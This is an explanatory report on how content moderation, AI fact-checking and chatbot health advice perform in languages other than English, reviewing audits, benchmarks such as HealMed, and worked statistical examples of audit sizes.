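The best-known evidence of a language gap in moderation is out of date. In April 2020 the campaign group Avaaz reported that Facebook had put warning labels on about 70% of the false English posts about COVID-19 in its sample, but only about 30% of the Spanish ones. A 2021 follow-up covered Instagram posts about the myth that vaccines make people's arms magnetic. About half of the 47 English posts had a label, but only one of the 30 Spanish posts did, according to CyberScoop's *Spanish-language misinformation about vaccines is evading Facebook's moderators*. Facebook objected that some of the posts were debunking the myth. Meta has since ended professional fact-checking in the United States, so Americans no longer get these labels in either language.

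Elsewhere, once a fact-checker has rated a claim, Meta's systems still look for copies and label them too. Mündges reports that Meta attached these labels to 49.3 million pieces of content in the European Union in 2025. Volunteers in the United States published about 50,000 notes in a year and a half. Comparing labelled posts with individual notes exaggerates the difference, because Meta can attach one note to several identical posts if raters agree. But even if each note went on 100 posts, the total would be only about five million.

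This kind of matching was already in use in 2021, when Facebook said it used the same technology in Spanish as in English. Matching needs an existing fact-check, so it helps most where fact-checkers are already active. Software can also match claims across languages, as researchers have done to trace rumours around the world, but this doesn't help with a local rumour that nobody has fact-checked in any language.

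Software that judges a post without a fact-check has improved, though unevenly. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested how well five openly available moderation systems could tell hateful messages from harmless ones that used similar words in 11 languages. The more capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew as the systems improved.

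Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, a vendor in this field, and the study did not cover health claims, which are probably harder for software to judge. A moderator can often recognise an insult from the message and its context, but needs medical evidence to know whether a herb lowers blood pressure.

### Can AI models do the checking?

A language model can give a verdict on a claim in seconds, including in languages where no fact-checker works. Saju and colleagues tested how reliable those verdicts are by giving five models 61,514 claims in 30 languages. Each model had to answer "true", "false" or "no verdict", and the team compared its answers with those of professional fact-checkers.

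OpenAI's GPT-4o was the most accurate, at 73.3%, but it gave no verdict on 43% of the claims. The accuracy figure can only refer to the claims it judged, so it gave the right verdict on about 42% of all the claims. The older GPT-3.5 was right on 69.4% of the claims it judged and left far fewer without a verdict, so it was right on about 58% of all the claims. A fact-checker who wants help sorting claims may prefer a model that gives no verdict when it is uncertain, but a missing verdict doesn't help a reader with no fact-checker to turn to.

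Accuracy varied between languages for all five models, but the team's detailed breakdown of errors by language and topic covers only GPT-3.5. It was wrong on 49.9% of the Serbian claims and 46% of the Arabic ones, but on 12.5% of the Dutch and 17.1% of the German. Health was one of its better subjects, with an error rate of 21.9%, compared with 37.1% for the economy and environment. Some of the difference between languages may come from the claims themselves, because fact-checkers in each country choose which claims to check, and the model found half-true claims harder than false ones.

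GPT-3.5 was right on 66% of the claims from before its training data ended and on 80% of the later ones, even though its training data should have contained less about the later claims. This suggests that the models were not relying only on facts they had learned. Saju and colleagues suggest that the models may have judged claims partly by tone and plausibility. OpenAI may also have updated the model after the official cut-off, or the later claims may have been easier. If style was the reason, a model could accept a false health claim written in the sober language of a medical leaflet.

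All these models are old, so their error rates are a poor guide to the frontier models of late 2026, especially those that can search the web before they answer. The training data of GPT-3.5 ended in September 2021, that of GPT-4o in October 2023 and that of Meta's two Llama 3.1 models in December 2023. The fifth model, Mixtral, has no public cut-off date. The test also left out every language with fewer than 100 usable claims, so it can't show how well these models would have done in Hausa or Swahili.

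Mündges cites an analysis that found eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes on X in the first three weeks of May 2026. AI contributors could help languages with too few writers, but they don't address the shortage of raters. The most prolific English contributor in DDIA's data, apparently an automated account that flagged cryptocurrency scams, submitted more than 43,000 notes, and only 3.1% were published.

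In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 55.5% of fact-checkers used AI for translation. 73% expected it to play a supporting role over the next three years, and only 5.8% expected it to play a leading one. More than a third complained that AI tools poorly support languages other than English.

Translation is probably the quickest way to help with claims that spread across languages. If a fact-checker has already rebutted a false cure in English, a good model can explain the rebuttal in Hausa within seconds. But most of the false claims that fact-checkers record appear in only one language. A rumour about a clinic in Kano, in northern Nigeria, may have no fact-check to translate, so someone would still have to call the clinic to find out whether it was true.

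## What have audits of chatbots' answers to patients' questions found?

Most audits have found that chatbots answer patients' questions somewhat better in English than in other languages, but the reported gap ranges from more than 30 percentage points to none, and some chatbots have scored higher in the other language. Part of this variation is real, because some chatbots perform much better than others outside English. The rest comes from the audits, many of which use too few questions to distinguish a moderate gap from chance.

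### How a paired audit works

A paired audit starts with questions that patients might ask. *Lost in Translation?* (Suvarnakar, Singh and colleagues, 2026; unrelated to the fact-checking study of that name) based 14 questions about digestive problems on popular Google searches in the United States. *Ensuring Accuracy and Equity in Vaccination Information From ChatGPT and CDC* (Joshi, Ha and colleagues, 2024) took 16 questions about childhood vaccines from the website of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Official questions come with a reliable reference answer, but a chatbot was probably trained on that answer. *Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Cancer Survivorship Questions in Hong Kong* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected real questions from cancer charities and online patient groups, and five clinicians chose the 25 most important.

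When an audit compares two languages, each question must mean the same thing in both. Ozcan and Allaf (2026), in *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns*, wrote 60 messages from imaginary patients with braces or aligners. One clinician translated them into Turkish and another back into English, which showed where the meaning had shifted.

An accurate translation may still differ from what a patient would type. For *Do LLMs Provide Consistent Answers to Health-Related Questions across Languages?*, Schlicht, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used Google Translate to translate English questions into Turkish and Chinese. Native speakers checked 50 translations in each language and found 84% of the Turkish and 98% of the Chinese translations satisfactory. They noticed that some used medical terms where ordinary people would use a folk name. Most audits translate out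 of English, so awkward wording usually puts the other language at a disadvantage. An and colleagues translated from Traditional Chinese into English instead.

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get answers of different quality. Alomair, Alsuwayq and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice*, asked three chatbots how people with diabetes should adjust their medicines while fasting. They asked each question twice, two weeks apart, in new sessions so that the chatbots could not draw on earlier conversations. The two answers got the same accuracy score only 67.4% of the time. Researchers who ask each question once, as several teams did, may therefore mistake random variation for a language gap.

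Finally, experts compare each answer with a guideline or reference answer, ideally without knowing which chatbot wrote it. As An and colleagues point out, the language can't be hidden from graders, because they have to read the answer. A grader who expects poor Turkish may unintentionally mark a Turkish answer down. Translating every answer into English first would hide the language, but the translation could repair clumsy wording or add new mistakes.

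Comparisons between languages are more reliable when the same bilingual experts grade both, because a strict grader then lowers both scores. In *Evaluating Internet-Based AI Chatbots as Unregulated Digital Health Resources*, Bashah, Quan and colleagues (2026) used a separate panel for each language to grade chatbots' advice on medical emergencies at the dentist's. A small gap between languages in their results could therefore come from differences between the panels rather than the chatbots.

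### XLingEval: GPT-3.5 in four languages

In *Better to Ask in English*, Jin, Chandra and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5, then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, using XLingEval, a framework that several later audits cite. They took 2,070 English health questions with expert answers, machine-translated them into Spanish, Chinese and Hindi, and measured correctness, consistency and what they call verifiability.

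To test correctness, the team had GPT-3.5 answer each question and then compare its answer with the expert's. It could label its answer as fuller and more suitable than the expert's, less so, contradictory, or neither similar nor contradictory. The table gives the totals across the team's three sets of questions.

| GPT-3.5's label for its own answer | English | Spanish | Chinese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
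| Fuller and more suitable than the expert's | 89.7% | 79.8% | 77.2% | 54.3% |
| Contradicts the expert's | 0.5% | 1.4% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

Contradictions were uncommon in both languages, but ten times as common in Hindi (111 answers) as in English (11). The paper's headline figure, an average 18% decrease in the better answers outside English, refers to percentage points.

GPT-3.5 probably graded its own answers too generously, since it rated nine in ten of them above those of experts. That alone wouldn't create a gap between languages, but it may also have graded less accurately in Hindi than in English. To check, medical experts reviewed 103 of its labels in each language. They agreed with about 94% of the English labels and 95% of the Spanish ones, but only 78% of the Chinese and 84% of the Hindi. Jin and colleagues found only two experts for Chinese and one for Hindi, so the scores are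 least certain in the two languages with the widest gaps.

To test consistency, the XLingEval team asked GPT-3.5 each question ten times in the same language and measured how similar the answers were. On one set of questions, the Hindi answers had about half as many pairs of neighbouring words in common as the English answers. Their score for similarity of meaning was only slightly lower, at 0.94 compared with 0.97 for English, so GPT-3.5 was mostly varying its wording. Spanish was close to English on both measures.

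To test verifiability, the team showed GPT-3.5 a question with a possible answer and asked whether the answer was correct. On the largest set of questions, it scored 0.85 in English and Spanish, 0.73 in Chinese and 0.65 in Hindi, where 1 is perfect. Many of the wrong answers it was shown were replies to other questions, which are easier to spot than plausible medical falsehoods, so the scores are weak evidence of whether GPT-3.5 could have caught a dangerous myth in any language.

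The team also tried MedAlpaca, a smaller model with extra medical training. The project's web page, *Better to Ask in English* (2024), reports that on the largest set of questions, MedAlpaca gave over 90% fewer better-than-expert answers in each of the other languages than in English. It often replied in the wrong language or repeated the same words. Both models are now far out of date, so XLingEval is most useful as a record of how wide the gap was in 2023.

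### What later audits found

The next table lists seven later audits that compared English directly with another language.

| Audit | Models and date | Questions | Graders | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suvarnakar and colleagues | GPT-4o, January 2025 version | 14 | 12 gastroenterologists | 73.3% of ratings "accurate" | Spanish 39.9% |
| Ozcan and Allaf | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash; May 2026 | 60 | 3 orthodontists | 3.92 out of 5 | Turkish 3.51 |
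| Alomair and colleagues | GPT-5.3, Gemini Flash 3.1, Copilot; March 2026 | 23 | The investigators | 8.0% harmful or against guidelines | Arabic 13.8% |
| Bashah and colleagues | ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and three others; March 2026 | 130 | 3 reviewers per language | 93.5% correct | Chinese 92.9%, Arabic 92.4% |
| *Autism-Related Information on Websites and General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and three others; mid-2025 | 24 | 2 raters | 8.3 out of 10 | Romanian 8.0 |
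| An and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro, best of four; March 2026 | 25 | 5 clinicians | 3.99 out of 5 | Traditional Chinese 4.21 |
| Joshi and colleagues | GPT-4, published 2024 | 16 | 2 bilingual coders | Almost no misinformation | Spanish: almost none |

The 73.3% and 39.9% from the gastroenterology audit are shares of the graders' ratings, not of ChatGPT's answers. Twelve doctors each scored the 14 answers in each language from 1 to 10, making 168 ratings per language, and any score above 5 counted as accurate. The results look better when each answer's scores are averaged, with all 14 English answers and nine of the 14 Spanish ones above 5.

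The published figures are also inconsistent. Suvarnakar and colleagues report a median Spanish score of 6, which would mean that at least half the Spanish ratings were above 5.

Some of the differences are still worrying. The answer on whether to keep taking blood thinners during a colonoscopy scored an average of 5.3 in English and 2.5 in Spanish, and the answer on the symptoms of colon cancer scored 7.7 and 4.3. But the Spanish answer on when to get tested for colon cancer was nearly as good as the English one (9.0 against 9.4). Because twelve doctors read the same answer, we can be fairly confident that a particular Spanish answer was poor, but 14 answers are too few to estimate how often GPT-4o gives poor answers in Spanish.

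In the orthodontic audit, 48 of the 60 Turkish answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash broke off before the end, and Ozcan and Allaf excluded them from the scores. They had capped the length of every answer and did not record why these 48 stopped, so a patient using the ordinary Gemini app might not have had the same problem.

Removing those answers slightly distorts the comparison, because Gemini scored highest in English and few of its Turkish answers remain. Without Gemini, the English average would be about 3.86, still well above the Turkish average of 3.51. Longer answers also tended to get higher scores, and GPT-4o's answers averaged about 190 words in Turkish and 288 in English. Ozcan and Allaf report that the gap in scores remained after they adjusted for length.

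Bashah and colleagues found an overall gap between languages of only about one percentage point, and the chatbots differed in which language they answered best. ChatGPT-5.2 was right 95.3% of the time in Chinese and 92.1% in English. DeepSeek-R1 was right 94.8% of the time in English and 90.8% in both Chinese and Arabic. The questions were ones a dentist might ask, so the results may not apply to patients' questions.

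The researchers collected 27,300 answers and call the overall difference between languages statistically significant. But they got 9,100 answers per language by asking 130 questions 70 times each, across five chatbots, two prompts and seven days. If each chatbot got the same questions right and wrong every day, there were only 1,300 separate results per language, and a gap of one point could easily be chance.

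Other audits found little or no gap. In one, five chatbots answering specific questions about autism averaged 8.3 in English and 8.0 in Romanian. Gemini did better in Romanian (9.0 against 8.3), while Copilot did worse (6.5 against 7.5). The difference between the averages was not statistically significant, but a test on five pairs of scores can detect only a large gap. The result is therefore evidence against a very large gap in Romanian, but weaker evidence that there is no gap.

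In Hong Kong, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did slightly better in Traditional Chinese than in English. The clinicians judged two of its 25 English answers unsafe and none of its Chinese ones. They called an answer unsafe if, for example, it recommended changing treatment without a doctor's approval or played down severe symptoms. Among the other three models, up to 24% of English answers and up to 20% of Chinese ones were judged unsafe.

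When the models gave unsafe answers in English, they tended to describe services that did not match those in Hong Kong or to interpret a patient's situation with too much certainty. When they gave unsafe answers in Chinese, they were more likely to tell patients how to manage a disease or to suggest unproven extra therapies. The models may have done well in Chinese partly because patients originally wrote the questions in that language. The chatbots could also search the web, where local pages useful to Hong Kong patients may be more common in Chinese.

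Joshi and colleagues asked GPT-4 each vaccine question three times in English and three times in Spanish. Neither of the two coders found serious misinformation in any of the 96 answers, and only three answers seemed slightly misleading to one of them. The Spanish was less natural, however, with some sentences following English word order and some answers using English phrases such as "herd immunity" in quotation marks.

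In *Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Their Responses to Most Searched Spanish Cancer Questions*, Cheng, Anampa and colleagues (2025) asked six versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 15 commonly searched cancer questions in Spanish in March 2024. Two Spanish-speaking oncologists, who did not know which chatbot wrote each answer, rated the answers' quality at an average of 3.5 out of 5. The answers scored only 35.6% for actionability, or how clearly they tell a patient what to do next. Paid versions did no better overall than free ones. The researchers did not ask the same questions in English, so their comparison with earlier English studies is only a rough guide.

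Two further audits found that chatbots generally gave better answers in English. In *Information Quality and Semantic Stability of AI Chatbot Responses* (Coşkun, Karaman and colleagues, 2026), experts rated seven chatbots' answers about dentures higher in English than in Turkish. *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* found that almost every chatbot scored higher in English than in German, even though German has plenty of digital text.

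### A worked example: diabetes medicines during Ramadan

Fasting from dawn to sunset can be dangerous for people who take insulin or other drugs that lower blood sugar. Alomair and colleagues wrote 23 patient scenarios, each giving age, type of diabetes and current medicines, and compared chatbots' advice on fasting with an international guideline. Answers were placed in the worst category if they contradicted the guideline or contained a harmful recommendation. That category included 19 of 138 Arabic answers (13.8%) and 11 of 138 English ones (8.0%).

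The rate in Arabic looks nearly twice as high, but with so few bad answers the difference could be luck. A standard way to judge this is to calculate a 95% confidence interval, a range of gaps that would be reasonably compatible with the data. The observed gap is 5.8 percentage points. If every answer were independent of the others, the standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance, would be:

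√(0.138 × 0.862 ÷ 138 + 0.080 × 0.920 ÷ 138) ≈ 0.037, or 3.7 points

The 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed gap, runs from about -1.5 to +13 points, so the results are compatible with Arabic being anywhere from slightly better to about 13 points worse.

The same approach shows how large the audit should have been. Suppose the true rates are exactly 13.8% and 8.0%, and researchers want an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result. The number of answers they need in each language is:

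(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.138 × 0.862 + 0.080 × 0.920) ÷ 0.058² ≈ 450

In this formula, 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the gap. With only 138 answers per language, the chance of detecting a gap of this size would be about one in three, so an audit that finds no significant gap may have been too small to detect one.

These calculations treat the 138 answers as independent, but they aren't, because they come from 23 scenarios that the team put to three chatbots on two days. Two confusing scenarios could produce 12 bad Arabic answers, more than the whole difference of eight between the languages. Repeating the same 23 questions would therefore add less information than the formula assumes. A better design would use about 75 scenarios, which would give 450 answers per language with the same three chatbots and two days.

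Using the same scenarios in both languages also helps, because a scenario that is hard in both raises both error rates and so does little to distort the gap between them. A proper analysis must account for both effects. Alomair and colleagues used a model that allowed for repeated scenarios and found no significant effect of language on accuracy (p = 0.79) or safety (p = 0.064). Their accuracy test used the whole scale, on which the two languages were almost level, with about 77% of answers in each fully matching the guideline.

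The results also differed by chatbot. ChatGPT gave seven worst-category answers in English and five in Arabic, while Gemini gave two in English and eight in Arabic. However, Gemini's Arabic answers had an average safety score of 2.98 out of 3, which is possible only if 45 of the 46 got full marks. Most of its eight worst-category answers must therefore have contradicted the guideline in ways the graders did not consider unsafe, so the 13.8% does not measure how often the chatbots gave dangerous advice.

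### Do the answers match across languages?

Schlicht and colleagues tested whether a model gives the same medical content in German, Turkish or Chinese as in English. They put a set of health questions to two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and two open models, Llama 3 70B and Command R+. An AI judge divided each answer into parts, such as the main conclusion and the advice on seeing a professional, and compared each part with its English counterpart.

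The main conclusions usually matched the English ones. For the two OpenAI models, 15% to 29% were inconsistent, depending on the model and language, compared with 26% to 38% for the open models. Caveats about individual patients were inconsistent much more often, at least 60% of the time for every model. Someone who asks in Turkish may therefore get the same basic answer as an English speaker but different warnings about who should be careful.

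"Inconsistent" could mean a flat contradiction, a partial overlap or a missing section, so these figures are not error rates. They also do not show which language had the better answer, and some differences may be justified if national guidelines differ. Agreement between the AI judge and human readers was only moderate in German, and somewhat better in Turkish and Chinese.

### Questions from real people in Nepal

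Most audits use tidy questions that researchers have written or translated. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries*, Sharma, Khadka and colleagues (2026) instead recruited 9,035 people across Nepal to ask their own questions. At workshops between October 2023 and February 2024, participants used their phones or laptops to chat with GPT-3.5, either alone or with retrieval from Nepali health materials. Four experts labelled the answers to 14,132 questions.

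The paper gives two sets of figures for its main findings. In the results section, 62.1% of answers were accurate and 0.74% were unsafe, while in the discussion section the figures are 58.8% and 0.32%. In both sets, about six in ten answers were accurate and fewer than one in a hundred were unsafe.

The low unsafe rate does not rule out other harmful advice, because the researchers defined "unsafe" as failing to deal properly with life-threatening violence, abuse or mental health problems. Under that definition, wrong advice about contraception would count as inaccurate but not as unsafe. The experts rated 13.8% of answers inaccurate.

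Only 35.1% of answers met all the researchers' criteria, mainly because 74% left out something important. The omissions were partly due to the researchers' length limit, which cut off 65% of answers mid-sentence.

Many people in the study typed Nepali in Roman letters instead of the Devanagari script, a problem that translated questions would miss. About 84% of the questions were in Nepali but only 73.5% of the answers were, which suggests that GPT-3.5 answered roughly one Nepali question in eight in English. On a sample of 100 questions, GPT-4 was accurate 50% of the time, compared with 26% for GPT-3.5. The sample was clearly harder than average, since GPT-3.5 did much better on the full set. Of GPT-4's 21 inaccurate answers, 17 were attempts to reply in Roman letters.

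The study can't measure a language gap because it has no matching set of English answers. The workshops also weren't private, since people sat in groups with a facilitator and may have seen each other's screens. This could help explain why sexual violence was the least discussed topic.

### Correcting a patient's false assumption

Patients' questions can contain false assumptions that a good answer should correct, as when the tuberculosis patient in the Hausa study felt well and asked about stopping treatment. *Safer in Translation?* (Palnitkar, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 500 questions about cancer, which native speakers translated into Hindi, Marathi, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu.

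An AI judge assessed whether each answer fully corrected the false assumption. GPT-3.5 Turbo fully corrected it in 47.5% of Hindi answers but only 10.0% of Tamil ones. GPT-4o's rate was between 78.0% and 85.6% in all five languages, which almost closed the gap between Hindi and Tamil.

The paper also lists a published English score of 5.8% for GPT-4o, which would mean the model did more than 14 times better in Hindi. That is hard to believe, and Palnitkar and colleagues warn against comparing the figures directly because they did not rerun the English test on their 500 questions. The English questions were designed to trip models up. Translation may have made the traps easier to spot, or the judge may have been more lenient outside English.

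### Why the results conflict

One reason is that the audits tested very different models. The Tamil score in the cancer test was 75 percentage points higher with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a larger difference than any gap between languages described above. Audits also take time to publish. The gastroenterology audit appeared in March 2026 but tested a version of GPT-4o from January 2025, and the Nepali study came out more than two years after its workshops. However, a newer model doesn't guarantee equal quality across languages, as the contrast between small and frontier models in Hausa shows.

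Many audits also rely on a few dozen questions or fewer. With 14 or 25 questions, two or three answers that happen to be bad can create a gap or hide one. Researchers may be more likely to publish a striking difference than an unremarkable one, which would make gaps look more common than they are.

Audits also use different scoring systems, so an answer free of misinformation, as GPT-4's vaccine answers were, can still lose marks in another audit for leaving something out or sounding unnatural. Results also depend on the task. Garg and Fetzer (2025), in *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?*, found that changing the type of claim affected accuracy more than changing the language. They had seven models judge 1,975 officially approved claims about food and health in 21 languages. Accuracy was about 97% in English, 98% in Portuguese and 89% in Persian, but every claim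 was true, so a model that agreed with everything would have scored 100%. On a more varied set of true and false claims in English, the same models were wrong between 28% and 44% of the time.

Most research on chatbots' health advice is in English, so there are few studies of any other language, and a single small one can strongly influence the conclusions. Even audits of other languages often begin with English questions. Suvarnakar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not look at what people search for in Spanish. If Spanish speakers have different worries about their digestion, such as concerns about a home remedy that English speakers have never heard of, a translated list of English searches won't include them.

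## Does the gap close with stronger models?

The gap is much smaller in stronger models, but it has not closed. On multiple-choice and logic questions about medicine, five leading proprietary models scored 2 to 5 percentage points lower in Swahili than in English, and 6 to 13 points lower in Zulu. Older open models lost far more. Five small local models were mostly right in English but mostly wrong in Hausa. There is some evidence that a frontier model does much better in Hausa, but it rests on very few answers.

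### The same questions in nine languages

*HealMed*, from August 2026, has 1,000 items in each of nine languages, which makes it much larger than most audits of consumer chatbots. Two bilingual medical experts checked every translation, and the second also checked the first's corrections.

Of the 1,000 items, 300 are multiple-choice questions, many from medical exams. In another 300, which test logic, the model decides whether a statement follows from a medical text, contradicts it or, in some cases, does neither. The remaining 400 are open questions that need a written answer.

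The team tested fourteen models on multiple-choice and logic questions. Five were proprietary, available only through a company's service. The other nine were open models, which anyone can download, and three of those had extra medical training. The team compared each model's average score in the six higher-resource languages with its average in three lower-resource ones, Thai, Swahili and Zulu. The proprietary models scored 1.9 to 5.5 points lower in the lower-resource languages but still averaged 79% to 84%. No open model averaged above about 60% in those languages.

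These averages understate the gap for Zulu speakers because they include Thai. Across all 14 models, scores averaged 5.9 points lower in Thai than in English, close to the drop in Japanese (6.1) and Chinese (6.5). The drop was 15.4 points in Swahili and 28.9 in Zulu. The table shows nine of the models and averages each score over the six sets of questions.

| Model | Type | English | Thai | Swahili | Zulu |
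|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Proprietary | 88.7% | 86.2% | 84.8% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Proprietary | 88.8% | 83.2% | 84.7% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Proprietary | 84.2% | 83.6% | 82.7% | 78.6% |
| o4-mini | Proprietary | 87.4% | 85.0% | 82.3% | 77.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Proprietary | 85.8% | 82.3% | 82.1% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Open | 77.4% | 73.7% | 58.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Open | 70.8% | 65.4% | 61.3% | 49.8% |
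| Qwen2.5 72B | Open | 77.0% | 70.4% | 45.3% | 25.7% |
| MediPhi 3.8B | Open, medical | 65.7% | 40.3% | 30.0% | 26.6% |

With 600 questions per language, a difference of two or three points for a single model could easily be chance, but the drop in Zulu is too large to be chance. On one set of 75 exam questions, Claude Opus 4.8 got 74 right in English and 59 in Zulu.

The models lost an average of 28.9 points in Zulu, but few lost close to that amount. The middle half of the 14 models' scores spanned 8.5 points in English and 44.4 in Zulu. Someone who chooses a model by its English score can therefore end up with one that does very poorly in Zulu. Qwen2.5 72B beat Gemma 3 27B by six points in English but trailed it by 24 in Zulu.

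The weakest models were close to guessing in some languages. On one set of logic items with three possible answers, MediPhi was right 86% of the time in English but 38% to 39% in Thai, Swahili and Zulu. Guessing would give about 33%.

Qwen3 32B took the tests with and without a mode that makes it reason step by step before answering. Reasoning raised its score from 67% to 82% in English and from 37% to 66% in Swahili, which cut the Swahili gap from about 30 points to 16. In Zulu, its score rose from 17% to 30%, but the gap stayed at about 50 points. Without reasoning, it got only one question right in one set of 75 Zulu questions. That is much worse than guessing, so it probably often failed to give the single-letter answer the test required.

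The proprietary models in *HealMed* are good at Zulu, but not necessarily because they are proprietary. Four of the five are newer than the open models, which came out between September 2024 and May 2025. Age can't be the whole explanation, though, since the proprietary o4-mini came out in the same month as the open Qwen3 32B and scored 78% in Zulu.

### Written answers

The open questions are closer to what a patient would ask. Members of the public sent half of them to the US National Library of Medicine. Ten models answered the 400 questions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the AI judge, scored each answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including completeness and safety.

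GPT-5.4 averaged 4.31 in the higher-resource languages and 4.35 in the lower-resource ones, and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 3.93 in both. All eight open models scored lower in the lower-resource languages. On questions from the public, Qwen2.5 72B scored 4.06 in English and 1.95 in Zulu. Across the ten models, 10.3% of English answers scored below 3, compared with 47.2% in Swahili and 59.7% in Zulu.

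These results look even better for the two proprietary models than the exam scores do, but the judge may be part of the reason. In English, it ranked Gemini 3 Flash last of the ten, below MediPhi, which Gemini had beaten by 23 points on the multiple-choice and logic questions. The judge evidently rewarded something besides medical knowledge, perhaps detail. In one example, it marked down a short Japanese answer for not comparing technologies, while a medical expert rated the answer much higher.

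*HealMed* compared the judge's scores with those of medical experts on 45 answers each in Thai, Chinese and Japanese. The averages were almost identical in Thai, but the judge's average was 0.44 points lower than the experts' in Chinese and 0.76 points lower in Japanese. Nobody made the same comparison in Swahili or Zulu. If the judge was unusually lenient in Zulu, GPT-5.4 could have done worse in that language without scoring lower. But a 0.76-point difference in strictness would not explain Qwen's loss of more than two points.

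Outright refusals were rare. GPT-4o, an older model that the team tested separately for refusals, refused 2% of the Zulu questions, 1.5% of the Swahili ones and none of the English ones. GPT-5.4 refused no questions in any of the three languages.

### How translated questions distort the scores

A model can get a Zulu question wrong because it is poor at Zulu or because the question is badly translated. To estimate the effect of bad translation, *HealMed* tested the models on both the original machine translations and versions corrected by experts. It then subtracted any change in the English score, which must come from chance because the English questions were the same both times. For example, if a model's score rises from 50% to 54% in Zulu after the corrections and from 80% to 81% in English, the adjusted shift in Zulu is three points.

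On the multiple-choice and logic questions, corrections shifted scores by an average of 4.9 points in Thai, 3.8 in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu, more than in any higher-resource language. These averages ignore the direction of each shift, so they do not show how much corrections raised scores, which went up on some sets of questions and down on others.

The Zulu figure is surprising, because the experts changed only about 1% of the words and had rated the machine translations at 4.6 out of 5 or higher for accuracy, fluency and completeness. A single wrong word can ruin an exam question, but chance probably explains part of the shift too. Each model answered each question only once, most with some randomness in their choice of words, and four of the six sets had only 75 questions. On a set that small, changing four answers from wrong to right would raise the score by more than five points. Random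 rises and falls don't cancel out here, because the average counts the size of each change and ignores its direction.

Whatever the cause, shifts of four to six points are as large as the proprietary models' average loss in the lower-resource group. The test can therefore show that a gap of 30 points is real, but not whether a gap of two or three points is.

On the open questions, the judge scored answers lower on the expert-reviewed version in 18 of 24 combinations of language and question set. The differences were small, at most 0.15 points. The team suggests that the judge may give higher scores to answers that follow the literal wording of a machine translation. Other multilingual tests rely on unreviewed translations, so they may slightly overstate how well models handle natural questions.

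Correct wording also depends partly on local custom. A Thai clinician told the team that many technical terms have no authoritative Thai translation, so doctors keep the English ones. Translating every term into Thai could therefore make a question harder for a Thai doctor to understand.

The gap also depends on the language in which a question was first written. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* compared 56 models on questions from English and Spanish sources. On questions originally in English, models scored significantly lower in most other languages, including higher-resource ones. On questions originally in Spanish, scores differed much less among higher-resource languages. Part of the apparent advantage of English over a language such as German may therefore come from testing with questions first written in English. But scores in Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu were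 much lower on both sets of questions.

### Small local models in Hausa

All but one of the open models in the *HealMed* tests have at least 27 billion parameters, too many to run on most laptops. The Hausa study that Gabriel and colleagues published in July 2026 tested five open models that are small enough, with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Two of them had medical training. The study also tested one frontier model, from Google's Gemini family.

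There were 12 questions in each language, four each on malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis. For each disease, one question asked about treatment, one described an emergency, one invited the model to approve something dangerous, and one asked whether a traditional remedy would be enough. In the sickle cell emergency, for example, the patient had chest pain, fever and trouble breathing.

For each question, Nigeria's national guidelines supplied a point the answer had to include and a list of statements it must not contain. A correct answer scored 2, and a vague or partial answer scored 1. A wrong, missing or unintelligible answer scored 0, and a harmful answer scored -1.

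| Models and questions | English | Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Five small local models, all 12 questions | 1.57 | -0.03 |
| The same five, tuberculosis questions only | 1.60 | 0.05 |
| One frontier model | 2.00 | 1.75 |

An average near zero can reflect unanswered questions as well as bad advice. MedGemma 4B, one of the medical models, timed out on most of the Hausa questions. Gemma 2 9B, which scored highest of the five in Hausa at 0.67, often refused to answer. Qwen2.5 7B's score fell the most, from 1.83 to -0.33, and it was one of the two models that most often gave harmful answers.

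The frontier model's scores are less certain than they look because they come from only eight answers, four in each language. Six models answering 12 questions in two languages should have produced 144 answers, but the study has only 128 because some requests to the frontier model failed. The study's averages for each disease add up only if all eight frontier answers were about tuberculosis, so the table has a separate row for those questions.

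Small models still score far below frontier models on the tuberculosis questions in Hausa. But the frontier model's average of 1.75 comes from only four answers, three correct and one partially correct. The study doesn't show how well that model handles malaria or sickle cell disease in Hausa, so its conclusion that neither the language nor the medical content is an obstacle goes too far.

We can be more confident that the small models did badly. The two raters scored every answer separately, and the second rater's average for the small models in Hausa was 0.18, also close to zero. Their kappa for correctness, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement. But neither rater had clinical qualifications, so a doctor might have judged some partial answers differently.

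Agreement on harm was low, with a kappa of 0.22. The raters agreed on 82.8% of the answers, but most answers were harmless, so they would often have agreed by chance. Under the first set of labels, the small models' harm rate was 5% in English and 38% in Hausa. The Hausa rate fell to 25% after the researchers decided to count an unusable reply as harmful only in an emergency. Both Hausa figures come from the same 60 answers, so the rate depends heavily on how harm is defined, but under either definition it was several times higher than in English.

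### Can more training close the gap?

*Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* introduced GlobMed, a collection of more than 800,000 medical questions and other items in 20 languages. A language model translated the items, further model-based steps revised the translations, and medical experts rated samples. *HealMed* took most of its translations from GlobMed and had its own experts correct them, so the two studies are not fully independent.

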